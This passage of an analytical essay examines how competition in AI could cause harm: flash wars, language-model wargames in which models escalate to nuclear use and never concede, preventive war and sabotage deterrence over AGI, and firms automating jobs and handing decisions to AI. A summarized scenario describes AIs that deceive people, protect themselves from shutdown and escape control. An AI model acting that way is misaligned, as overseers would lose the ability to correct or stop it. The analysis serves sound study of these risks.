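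Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate on behalf of CME Group, the exchange's owner, said that a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second had triggered the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. CME Group partly credits the pause for this. It has an interest in doing so, but the timing supports the claim.

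No person ordered the pause, so a machine can stop other machines if people agree on the rule beforehand. But the rule covered only futures. Some shares kept falling, and one that had opened above $40 traded at a penny before closing above $40 again. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index had fallen more than 9 percent from the previous day's close without triggering the market-wide halt. She said the exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

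A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel trades after the close, but no institution can pause both armies in a war, and a missile strike can't be undone. Falling share prices also eventually attract bargain hunters, whereas an attack on an airbase draws in no one with an interest in calming the conflict. The regulators had a record of every trade and still took almost five months to publish their findings. Officers in a flash war would have only partial records and perhaps a few minutes to work out what had happened.

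War is safer than the market in one respect, because computers can trade a contract almost instantly, while ships and aircraft take hours to arrive and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. A ten-second cycle is plausible for cyberattacks or for drones already close to each other, but much less so for a whole war. The more likely danger is that a few minutes of automated fighting will leave people in charge of a slower crisis they no longer understand.

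### Wargames and artificial leaders

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), used a wargame to examine how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence. Deterrence has mostly depended on people understanding other people. According to the study's summary, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Future of War*, it now involves "a number of additional pathways", which presumably include people interpreting machines and machines interpreting people. A wargame can reveal how a crisis could go wrong, but not how often it would. Wong and colleagues recommended playing out more scenarios and testing new weapons for their potential to escalate a conflict.

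Later studies let language models make the decisions. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes two from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Both studies used models that are now at least two years old.

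Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all, but in games with a deadline it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won 75 percent.

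Payne also built accidents into the games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of these accidents. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

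The accidents in Payne's two games happened late in the crisis, unlike the malfunction in the overview's story, which turns peace into war. GPT-5.2 had already climbed close to the top of the escalation ladder, and the accident pushed it the rest of the way.

The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, so escalating was often the way to win. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The games also don't test speed, because a deadline set a last turn rather than reducing the time to think, and neither side could act again until the other had finished.

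A game in which a model plays a president also can't show how a real command system would behave. A real system has radars that give false readings, standing orders, communication links that fail and officers who may refuse to obey, and a flash war would depend on how these interact. The game replaces them with a description of the crisis and a list of options, so it can't show how often a sensor would raise a false alarm or how much authority a general would give to software. Unlike a human president, the model also has no family who could die in the war.

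Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The results are more relevant to the advice AI might give. RAND researchers have pointed out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. An adviser that never recommends a concession could make a crisis worse even if people make every decision. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, raises a similar worry about defence planners who rely on brittle AI recommendations they can't inspect.

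### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly said they would keep people involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use these weapons. In November 2024, according to the White House's account of their meeting, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement included Russia. Both are political promises without inspections, so other governments have no way to check whether they are kept.

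Petrov had to decide whether to believe a warning, not whether to launch. Under the narrower 2024 promise, software could do that job as long as a leader made the final decision. The 2022 promise also covers informing the decision, so it would probably rule this out.

A weapon that people launch can also operate largely on its own afterwards. RAND researchers describe Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-armed underwater drone. It would cross the ocean and evade American defences by itself, because communicating with it underwater would be difficult.

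Governments have no dedicated treaty for other autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some of these weapons don't use AI and that many military drones aren't autonomous. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

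The latest UN talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts can recommend making it binding, but the conference did not authorize them to negotiate a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiations.

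About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers and former military officials now suggest that states prepare to negotiate outside the convention.

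A binding treaty might not prevent a flash war. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are unpredictable, mainly to protect civilians. A system that only shoots at missiles could be legal under those rules. Such a system could be predictable in tests but behave unpredictably against an enemy's system, because *R* depends on both sides. The convention covers only conventional weapons, which leaves out nuclear command and probably most cyberattacks.

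### Is a false alarm an accident or a race harm?

The removal test excludes organizational failure, so suppose two rival armies are both well run. Neither wants a war, and their software retaliates against attacks exactly as they intended. Their sensors are the best anyone can build, but the two armies together still have one serious false alarm per century on average. If *R* is 1.5, the chance of a runaway exchange within thirty years is still about one in six.

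It would be fair to call connecting an imperfect sensor to automatic weapons an organizational failure if either army could have made itself safer by keeping people in charge. In the overview's story, though, the leaders understand the danger and automate because they think waiting would leave them defenceless. They may be wrong, particularly if their weapons would survive a first strike. If they are right, better management wouldn't help them much.

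A flash war that starts with a false alarm is therefore both an accident and a race harm. The false alarm is the accident. If *R* were 0.8, it would lead to about five attacks, which could kill people but would probably not be a catastrophe. In a flash war, however, competition has led both sides to automate so much that *R* is above 1. The false alarm is like the match in the earlier forest fire example, and the race is like the dry weather. This makes the race a risk factor, even if it accounts for nearly all the deaths.

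The race is more plausibly a source of risk when nothing malfunctions. Strategists call escalation accidental when it starts with an event that nobody intended, and inadvertent when someone acts deliberately without realizing that the other side will see the act as a step toward war. Suppose one army moves its armed drones closer to the border to protect them from a storm. The other army's system correctly detects the movement and launches interceptors. The first army's system correctly detects the interceptors and destroys the sites they came from. Both governments approved these rules of response because each feared that the other would be faster.

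The Flash Crash suggests this is possible. Schapiro's preliminary testimony reported no evidence of a typing error or hacking, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The fund's program followed its owner's instructions. An army could test its own system for years without finding the problem, because the test would also need to include the enemy's secret software.

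This example passes the removal test if the two armies automated because each feared the other's speed, since the race then started the chain of events. If they automated to save on soldiers' pay, they would have coupled their defences without racing, and the storm would have led to the same war.

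## War over who leads in AI

A government could also start a war over AI on purpose, because it expects a rival's lead to leave it defenceless. The fighting need not involve any AI. For example, the attacker might bomb a data centre with aircraft designed in the 1970s.

Political scientists call it preventive war when a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. On one reading of 1914, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise, but let Russia mobilize first so they could blame it for the war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war as its own catastrophic risk, alongside misuse and takeover by misaligned AI. They think it is especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

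### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that can foresee the likely result should prefer to settle. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they might still fight even if neither makes a mistake. Robert Powell later argued that large, rapid shifts in power are the common element in several explanations of war.

Suppose states A and B are disputing something worth 100 to each. If they fight now, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and the war does 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. But B is developing AI that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.3.

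| | A's chance of winning | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | What A could get in a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| After B has the AI | 0.3 | 20 | 60 | 20 to 40 |

Once B has the AI, it can get 60 by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves A at most 40. B could promise today to let A keep 55, and both would do better under that promise than in a war now. But once B is stronger, it will do better by breaking the promise, and no court can enforce it. A expects this, so it attacks now and gets 50 on average instead of 40 or less. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

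In general, let A's chance of winning fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, let the stake be *S*, and let war cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B. War now is worth *p*₁*S* − *c*A to A, and waiting is worth at most *p*₂*S* + *c*B. A attacks if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > (*c*A + *c*B) / *S*.

The expected fall in A's chance of winning has to exceed the two sides' combined costs as a share of the stake. Here the fall is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2 of the stake. If the war cost each side 15 instead of 10, both figures would be 0.3. If the combined costs exceeded the whole stake, no fall would be large enough.

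Uncertainty about whether the AI will work also weakens the case for war. If A thinks B's project has only an even chance of working, the expected fall is 0.15, which is too small to justify war. A would have to put the chance above two in three.

The example simplifies by assuming that an attack is sure to end B's rise and that the two sides divide the stake only once, after the shift. If A could enjoy the whole 100 for several years first, waiting might be worth more than war. The condition also assumes that A gets the best split B would accept. If A expected to get less, a smaller fall might be enough to make it attack.

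### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war over AGI. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of the RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, states the second finding in terms of "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. The difference matters because a government might bomb a data centre without starting a wider war.

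The RAND study sets out four variables, which *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes in full. The expected shift in power and the cost of acting are the two sides of the inequality above. The other two variables are how well an attack would work and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including the possibility that a stronger rival would make excessive demands.

According to the study, the danger of war is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes that much depends on whether leaders believe in AGI at all. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

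One plausible reason the leading state would be the more likely attacker is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do and may have the means to win with few losses. A state without AGI would have to attack a strong rival because of a forecast. In the closest precedent, however, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it. One case can't refute the finding about which attack is more likely, but it fits the judgement that war is unlikely overall.

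Forecasts about AGI are unusually uncertain. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past shifts in power and on nuclear proliferation, points out that this uncertainty could make war more or less likely. Some leaders might attack because they can't rule out the worst, while others might be unwilling to risk a war over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

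### What nuclear weapons change

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify an attack. He points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome.

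To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one from reaching its target. Destroying them would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers in a single operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Stopping them would require intercepting smuggled bombs as well as missiles. Fearon thinks neither is likely to succeed. If he is right, war between nuclear powers is less likely, because AGI would take away little of the weaker state's security and the damage from fighting would be enormous.

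But leaders act on what they believe, so a war over AGI could start even if AGI is never built. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that the fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

It is also unclear whether a slower race would make war less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, and governments that fear an attack on their laboratories seem unlikely to provide it.

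### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn the temptation to attack into a deterrent. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which no great power tries to dominate its rivals with superintelligence because each expects the others to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

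States have sabotaged each other's technology before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly put 1,000 centrifuges out of action at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. A state loses much less by this kind of sabotage than by going to war. If A lost only 1 by attacking, and the attack was certain to work and provoked nothing worse, even a small expected loss of power could justify it.

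TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stalemate that the name MAIM recalls. But nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, while MAIM works by wrecking a project before it succeeds. MAIM is also supposed to work before anyone has superintelligence, whereas the nuclear stalemate became possible only once both superpowers had the bomb.

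Critics doubt that governments could see enough of their rivals' AI progress for MAIM to work. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts how the United States detected a secret Soviet nuclear test because aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. AI progress leaves no such traces. Rivals' technical advances have also come as a shock, including Sputnik in 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that better verification would help. That is fair, but until such verification exists, governments following MAIM would have to decide on sabotage with poor information.

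A threat also needs a threshold for carrying it out. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, objects that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that a vague threat can still work, since no enemy has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. The grid is an easier case, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a laboratory where AI does nearly all the research may look the same from outside as one where it does all of it.

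The most serious objection is that a state may have little to lose by ignoring the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection, push it toward less alarming research methods, and reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. These are real benefits, but they would do more to delay a determined rival than to deter one. Hendrycks and Khoja are vague about what happens after the delay, saying only that other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps".

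Rehman and colleagues also worry about escalation, particularly if a government attacks too early on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think escalation would be less likely if governments used gradually harsher measures than if they scrambled to attack without a plan. They concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

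The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. The RAND study of preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, because rivals are less tempted to launch an attack that is unlikely to work. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Both could be right at different times, because finished defences discourage an attack, but a rival may see their construction as its last chance to strike.

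Everyone in this debate has to assume something about what China's leaders expect. The first premise of IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. But if China's leaders share Fearon's confidence in nuclear weapons, they have much less reason for sabotage.

Other proposals aim to weaken the motive for an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This addresses the commitment problem directly but is also subject to it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American assurances would comfort Russia. Restraint would have to be visible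 and hard to reverse to be more credible than B's promise to let A keep 55.

### Would safer AI prevent the war?

Suppose every AI system does what its owner intends, every laboratory is well run and nobody uses AI to hurt anyone. The weaker state still has a reason to attack, because its rival is about to become stronger. Preventive war therefore passes the removal test, and more clearly than a flash war that starts with a false alarm. Reliable AI might make preventive war more likely, since an AGI that its owner can control offers a bigger advantage than one that its owner might lose control of.

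Attackers often fear future misuse, but war can start without that fear. In the worked example, B never harms anyone with its AI. It only demands a larger share because it has become stronger, and A fights to avoid that.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a race is necessary for war. As with the sensors that could unsettle nuclear deterrence, a rival fears the shift in power, and Russia might attack without being a serious competitor in AI. A race makes the shift come sooner and leaves less time for reassurance. It starts the chain of events only if the shift would otherwise have been slow or uncertain enough for the weaker state to wait.

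Most preventive attacks would also fall far short of a catastrophe. Wrecking a data centre might kill nobody. A million deaths would probably require a wider war between major powers, which both sides may want to avoid.

Chin's model connects an AI race to war more loosely. The race raises tension between states, an event of almost any kind then sets off a conflict, and the conflict becomes a war. Chin calls this a second-order risk because the harm comes from the race to develop AI, not from the use of AI. Chin compares it to the Cold War, when superpower rivalry made local wars such as those in Vietnam and Afghanistan much worse. The race is a risk factor on this path because it worsens quarrels that already exist. Chin also labels the risk unintentional, which fits a crisis that gets out of hand but not a war that a government plans.

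AI is part of the explanation for a war if expectations about AI make the attack seem worthwhile. Some might still object that this is a risk of war and not a risk of AI. The bargaining problem is the same whether the new source of power is AI, nuclear weapons or Russian industry, and Chin thinks the remedies have more to do with managing relations between countries than with how anyone builds AI. But by that standard, a pandemic engineered with AI's help would be a risk of biology and not of AI. The objection is useful for deciding who should deal with the problem, since diplomats can do more about it than safety engineers can.

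The other objection is that a deliberate attack is malicious, so it belongs under misuse. But a government that fires ordinary missiles at a data centre isn't using AI. Misuse is a better label if it sabotages the centre with an AI cyberweapon. Even then, malice explains little about the attack, because the attacker would have accepted a fair settlement if it could have relied on one.

The two sides would disagree about who the aggressor was. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a bid for total dominance. Either way, the leader who ordered the attack could have refused, so preventive war does poorly on the responsibility test, though it passes the removal test.

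## Pressure on companies to automate jobs and hand over decisions

An insurance company could replace its call-centre staff with AI that follows rules written by its managers. Many people would lose their jobs, but the managers would still run the company. People at another insurer could all keep their jobs but give up much of their control, if the company required them to carry out whatever an AI decides about claims, prices and hiring.

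A company automates jobs because its rivals have lower costs, and it lets AI make decisions because its rivals react faster. Discussions of the corporate race often treat these two changes as one, perhaps because the same software can bring about both.

### The overview's autonomous economy

Hendrycks and colleagues combine both changes in a short story called "Autonomous Economy". People start by letting AI draft their emails. It is faster and better at this than they are, so they give it more work and supervise it less. Some companies automate whole departments, and their rivals follow for fear of being left behind. AIs make more of the decisions and deal more with one another. Business then moves too fast for people to follow, which gives companies a reason to hand over still more, until AI runs the entire economy.

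By this point people have little reason to learn anything, because AI does almost everything better. Over time they lose the ability to look after and govern themselves. They also spend more time with AI companions, which never require them to compromise, and get worse at cooperating with one another. Some people decide that AIs deserve rights, so switching off certain systems is no longer an option. Meanwhile, companies have kept copying the AIs that perform best, including some that deceive people or protect themselves. These AIs end up pursuing their own goals without regard for human wellbeing and are almost impossible to stop.

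The story ends in a rogue AI catastrophe, but the people in it lose control of their society before any AI acts against them.

People first delegate work to AI because it is convenient, and competition then speeds this up. A company with no rivals would also want to automate its call centre to save money. By the single-developer test, the race is therefore responsible only for the automation that would not have happened without rivals.

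Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies that refuse to use AI to lose out, much as a clothing company with hand looms would lose to one with industrial looms. That is plausible, but industrial looms also made cloth cheaper, so pressure from rivals can be useful. Competition causes too much automation only if it leads companies to automate more than they would if they could all decide together.

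### Ten firms and their customers

Suppose that automating one job saves a firm $2. The worker who loses the job has less to spend, which costs the ten firms in the market $10 in lost sales, shared equally. The firm that automates bears only $1 of this loss, so it comes out $1 ahead, while the other nine lose $1 each.

The table shows what happens to one firm's profit if each firm has a single job it could automate.

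| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its worker | 0 | −9 |
| The firm automates | +1 | −8 |

Automating leaves the firm better off by 1 in both columns, so all ten firms automate. Each then ends up 8 worse off than if none had. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with ten players instead of two.

A single firm serving the whole market would bear the full 10 in lost sales, so it would not automate a job to save 2. With five firms, each would bear 2 and just break even, so automation is profitable only with more than five. Each additional rival makes it easier for a firm to ignore the damage it does, although economists usually expect competition to benefit customers.

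The example depends on the lost sales exceeding the savings. A worker whose lost spending comes to 10 must have earned at least 10, so AI that saves only 2 must cost at least four fifths as much as the worker. If the worker instead earned 10 but spent only half of it on these firms' products, and AI cost 3, each automated job would save 7 and reduce sales by 5. Even a firm with no competitors would then automate, so the worker would lose the job with or without a race.

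### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) develops this idea into a fuller model. Identical firms each decide once, at the same time, what share of their tasks to give to AI. Workers who lose their jobs recover part of their wages through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the firms' products, while owners spend none of their profits on those products. Every firm can foresee how layoffs will affect sales. Unlike in the ten-firm example, each task is harder to automate than the one before, so firms may automate only some of their tasks.

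Let *s* be the saving from automating one task, *ℓ* the sales that all the firms together lose as a result, *N* the number of firms, and *k* how quickly automation gets harder. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*,

while the share that would maximize the firms' combined profits is

(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*.

Both shares must be between 0 and 1. The formulas differ only because each firm counts its own part of the lost sales, *ℓ*/*N*, instead of the whole loss.

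If the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, *s* is 0.7. If workers who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their wages, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products, *ℓ* is 0.35. If *k* is 1 and there are seven firms, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although their combined profits would be highest at 35 percent. Workers and owners would both be better off at the lower level.

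More capable AI makes the trap worse in this model. If AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating. Because every firm does this, none gains customers, and all of them end up automating even more. Falling wages would reduce the incentive to automate by making workers cheaper compared with AI, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this solves the problem only by making workers poorer.

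The effect reverses if people who lose their jobs move into better-paid ones. They then spend more, but each firm that automates receives only a small part of the benefit, so firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this could happen, for example because building data centres creates skilled jobs. But they consider too much automation more likely, because people who lost their jobs in the past have typically suffered large and lasting losses of income.

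The model gives less support to the claim that a race causes mass unemployment than the paper's title suggests. If automation were easier, with *k* at 0.3 instead of 1, both formulas would give more than 100 percent, meaning that a monopolist would automate every task just as competing firms would. If AI becomes cheap and easy enough to install, competition may explain none of the job losses, even though workers lose just as much.

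In the basic model, firms make the same amount of goods however many people they replace, and weaker demand lowers prices without reducing output. Wages and profits fall, which could be very bad for people with no other income.

### Which remedies work

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies in their model. The ten-firm example shows why most of them fail to stop the excess automation.

| Policy | What it does in the ten-firm example | Does it stop the excess? |
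|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Raises sales equally for firms that automate and firms that don't | No |
| A 50 percent tax on profits | Cuts the gain from automating from 1 to 0.5 | No |
| An agreement among the firms | Each firm still gains 1 by breaking it | No |
| Retraining | Helps workers earn again, so fewer than 10 in sales disappear | Partly |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Returns some of the savings to people who spend them | Partly |
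| A tax of 9 on each automated job | Turns the gain of 1 into a loss of 8 | Yes |

The tax works because it charges each company for the 9 in sales that its rivals would lose if it automated. Bargaining between a company and its own staff can't do the same, since nine tenths of the lost sales fall on other companies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also doubt that companies could limit one another's automation through repeated dealings, because automation is expensive to undo and rivals can't easily see how much of it a company has done.

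A tax authority could require companies to report how much they automate, but it would still have to decide what counts as an automated job. If a company uses AI instead of hiring a tenth accountant, for example, it may not be clear whether it has automated a job. Companies might also move the work to a country that doesn't tax automation, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge.

Their conclusion that only a tax works depends on leaving out other parts of the economy. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) starts from the same problem, in which each firm ignores the sales other firms lose when it automates, but adds a central bank. If the bank does nothing, weak demand can cause a slump with high unemployment. If it cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, companies invest more, output grows, and workers eventually consume more than before.

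The central bank can't always manage this alone. Inflation rises at first, and interest rates may later fall to zero, leaving no room for further cuts. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to employ and supports their spending. They treat a slump as a possibility and don't call it the most likely outcome.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas look for a policy that reduces automation to the level that is best for the firms as a group, while Fornaro and Wolf assume that firms automate as much as the technology allows and ask how to keep people employed anyway. The second question is more useful to a government mainly worried about unemployment, and a tax on automation isn't the only answer to it.

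### Are rivals causing the job losses?

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present this as a sign that companies are heading into the trap. But a company with no competitors would also have reason to cut jobs it thought unnecessary. Better evidence of a race would be a company that wanted to keep its staff but let them go because a rival had cut its prices.

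Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite a study by Boshuo Li and colleagues as evidence that competitive pressure speeds up the adoption of AI. But they had earlier described the study as finding that companies invest in AI automation when they face scrutiny over labour issues, which is not pressure from rivals.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses from AI in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Employment at the companies in the sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew about 4 percent.

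Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap for young workers came mainly from companies hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Both findings fit with AI replacing some junior work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

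Remote work may explain some or all of the relative decline in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are often ones that people can do from home. When the study estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Forked Lightning's commentary on the study, the decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University (2026) describes another study, by the economist Joshua Mask, which found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent negative effect of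 exposure to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the differences predate ChatGPT, but reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later decline is new. The gap they found also remains when they control for remote work, and one of their measures uses data that Lambert and Schindler supplied. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain. Those declines also began in 2022, so they don't settle the matter.

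Remote work alone can't easily explain why the gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026, so AI has probably played some part, though how large a part is much less clear. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the payroll study would not show that rivals forced employers to use it, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations by their exposure to AI and don't compare employers by how many competitors they have. Surveys they cite, in which close to half of American workers use AI, don't show this either, since someone may use a chatbot at work simply because it saves an hour.

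The layoff model provides a better test of whether competition is causing too much automation. If it is, profits should fall during mass layoffs, most of all in industries with many small firms. If AI is merely useful, companies that replace workers should become more profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, but they acknowledge that job losses have so far been too small and too slow for the test to work.

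### When AI makes the decisions

A company that competes on speed has a reason to let AI make decisions even if this saves no wages. Suppose two online shops sell the same goods. One lets AI change its prices every minute, while the other waits for a manager to approve new prices each morning. The second shop's prices will often be too high when demand falls and too low when demand rises. It can catch up by letting AI change prices without the manager's approval. Neither shop would be at a disadvantage if both kept their managers, and a shop without rivals would lose much less by waiting until morning.

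Companies also stop checking AI for reasons unrelated to competition. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the more reliable AI becomes, the more it costs to give people an incentive to oversee it well. Part of the difficulty is that finding each mistake takes more checks. If an AI makes one mistake in a thousand decisions and each check costs $5, a company spends $5,000 to catch one mistake. Even a monopolist will stop checking if a typical mistake costs it less than that. If the mistake mostly harms other people, the company may stop even when the total damage is much larger.

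The layoff model doesn't cover this kind of delegation. In the model, firms replace workers with AI, but their human owners still decide how much to automate and correctly foresee the results. The trap and the handover of nearly all company decisions to AI could each happen without the other.

Delegation could have the largest effects inside AI laboratories, because their systems can help design later ones. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AIs that decide which other AIs companies should copy and how to modify them. A laboratory that delegates these decisions could lose influence over every system that follows, whereas a shop that delegates pricing loses control only of its prices. A laboratory that waited for a researcher to approve each experiment would fall behind a rival whose AI ran experiments all night. But a laboratory without rivals would also want a capable AI researcher, so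 heavy use of AI in research is not enough to show that a race is responsible.

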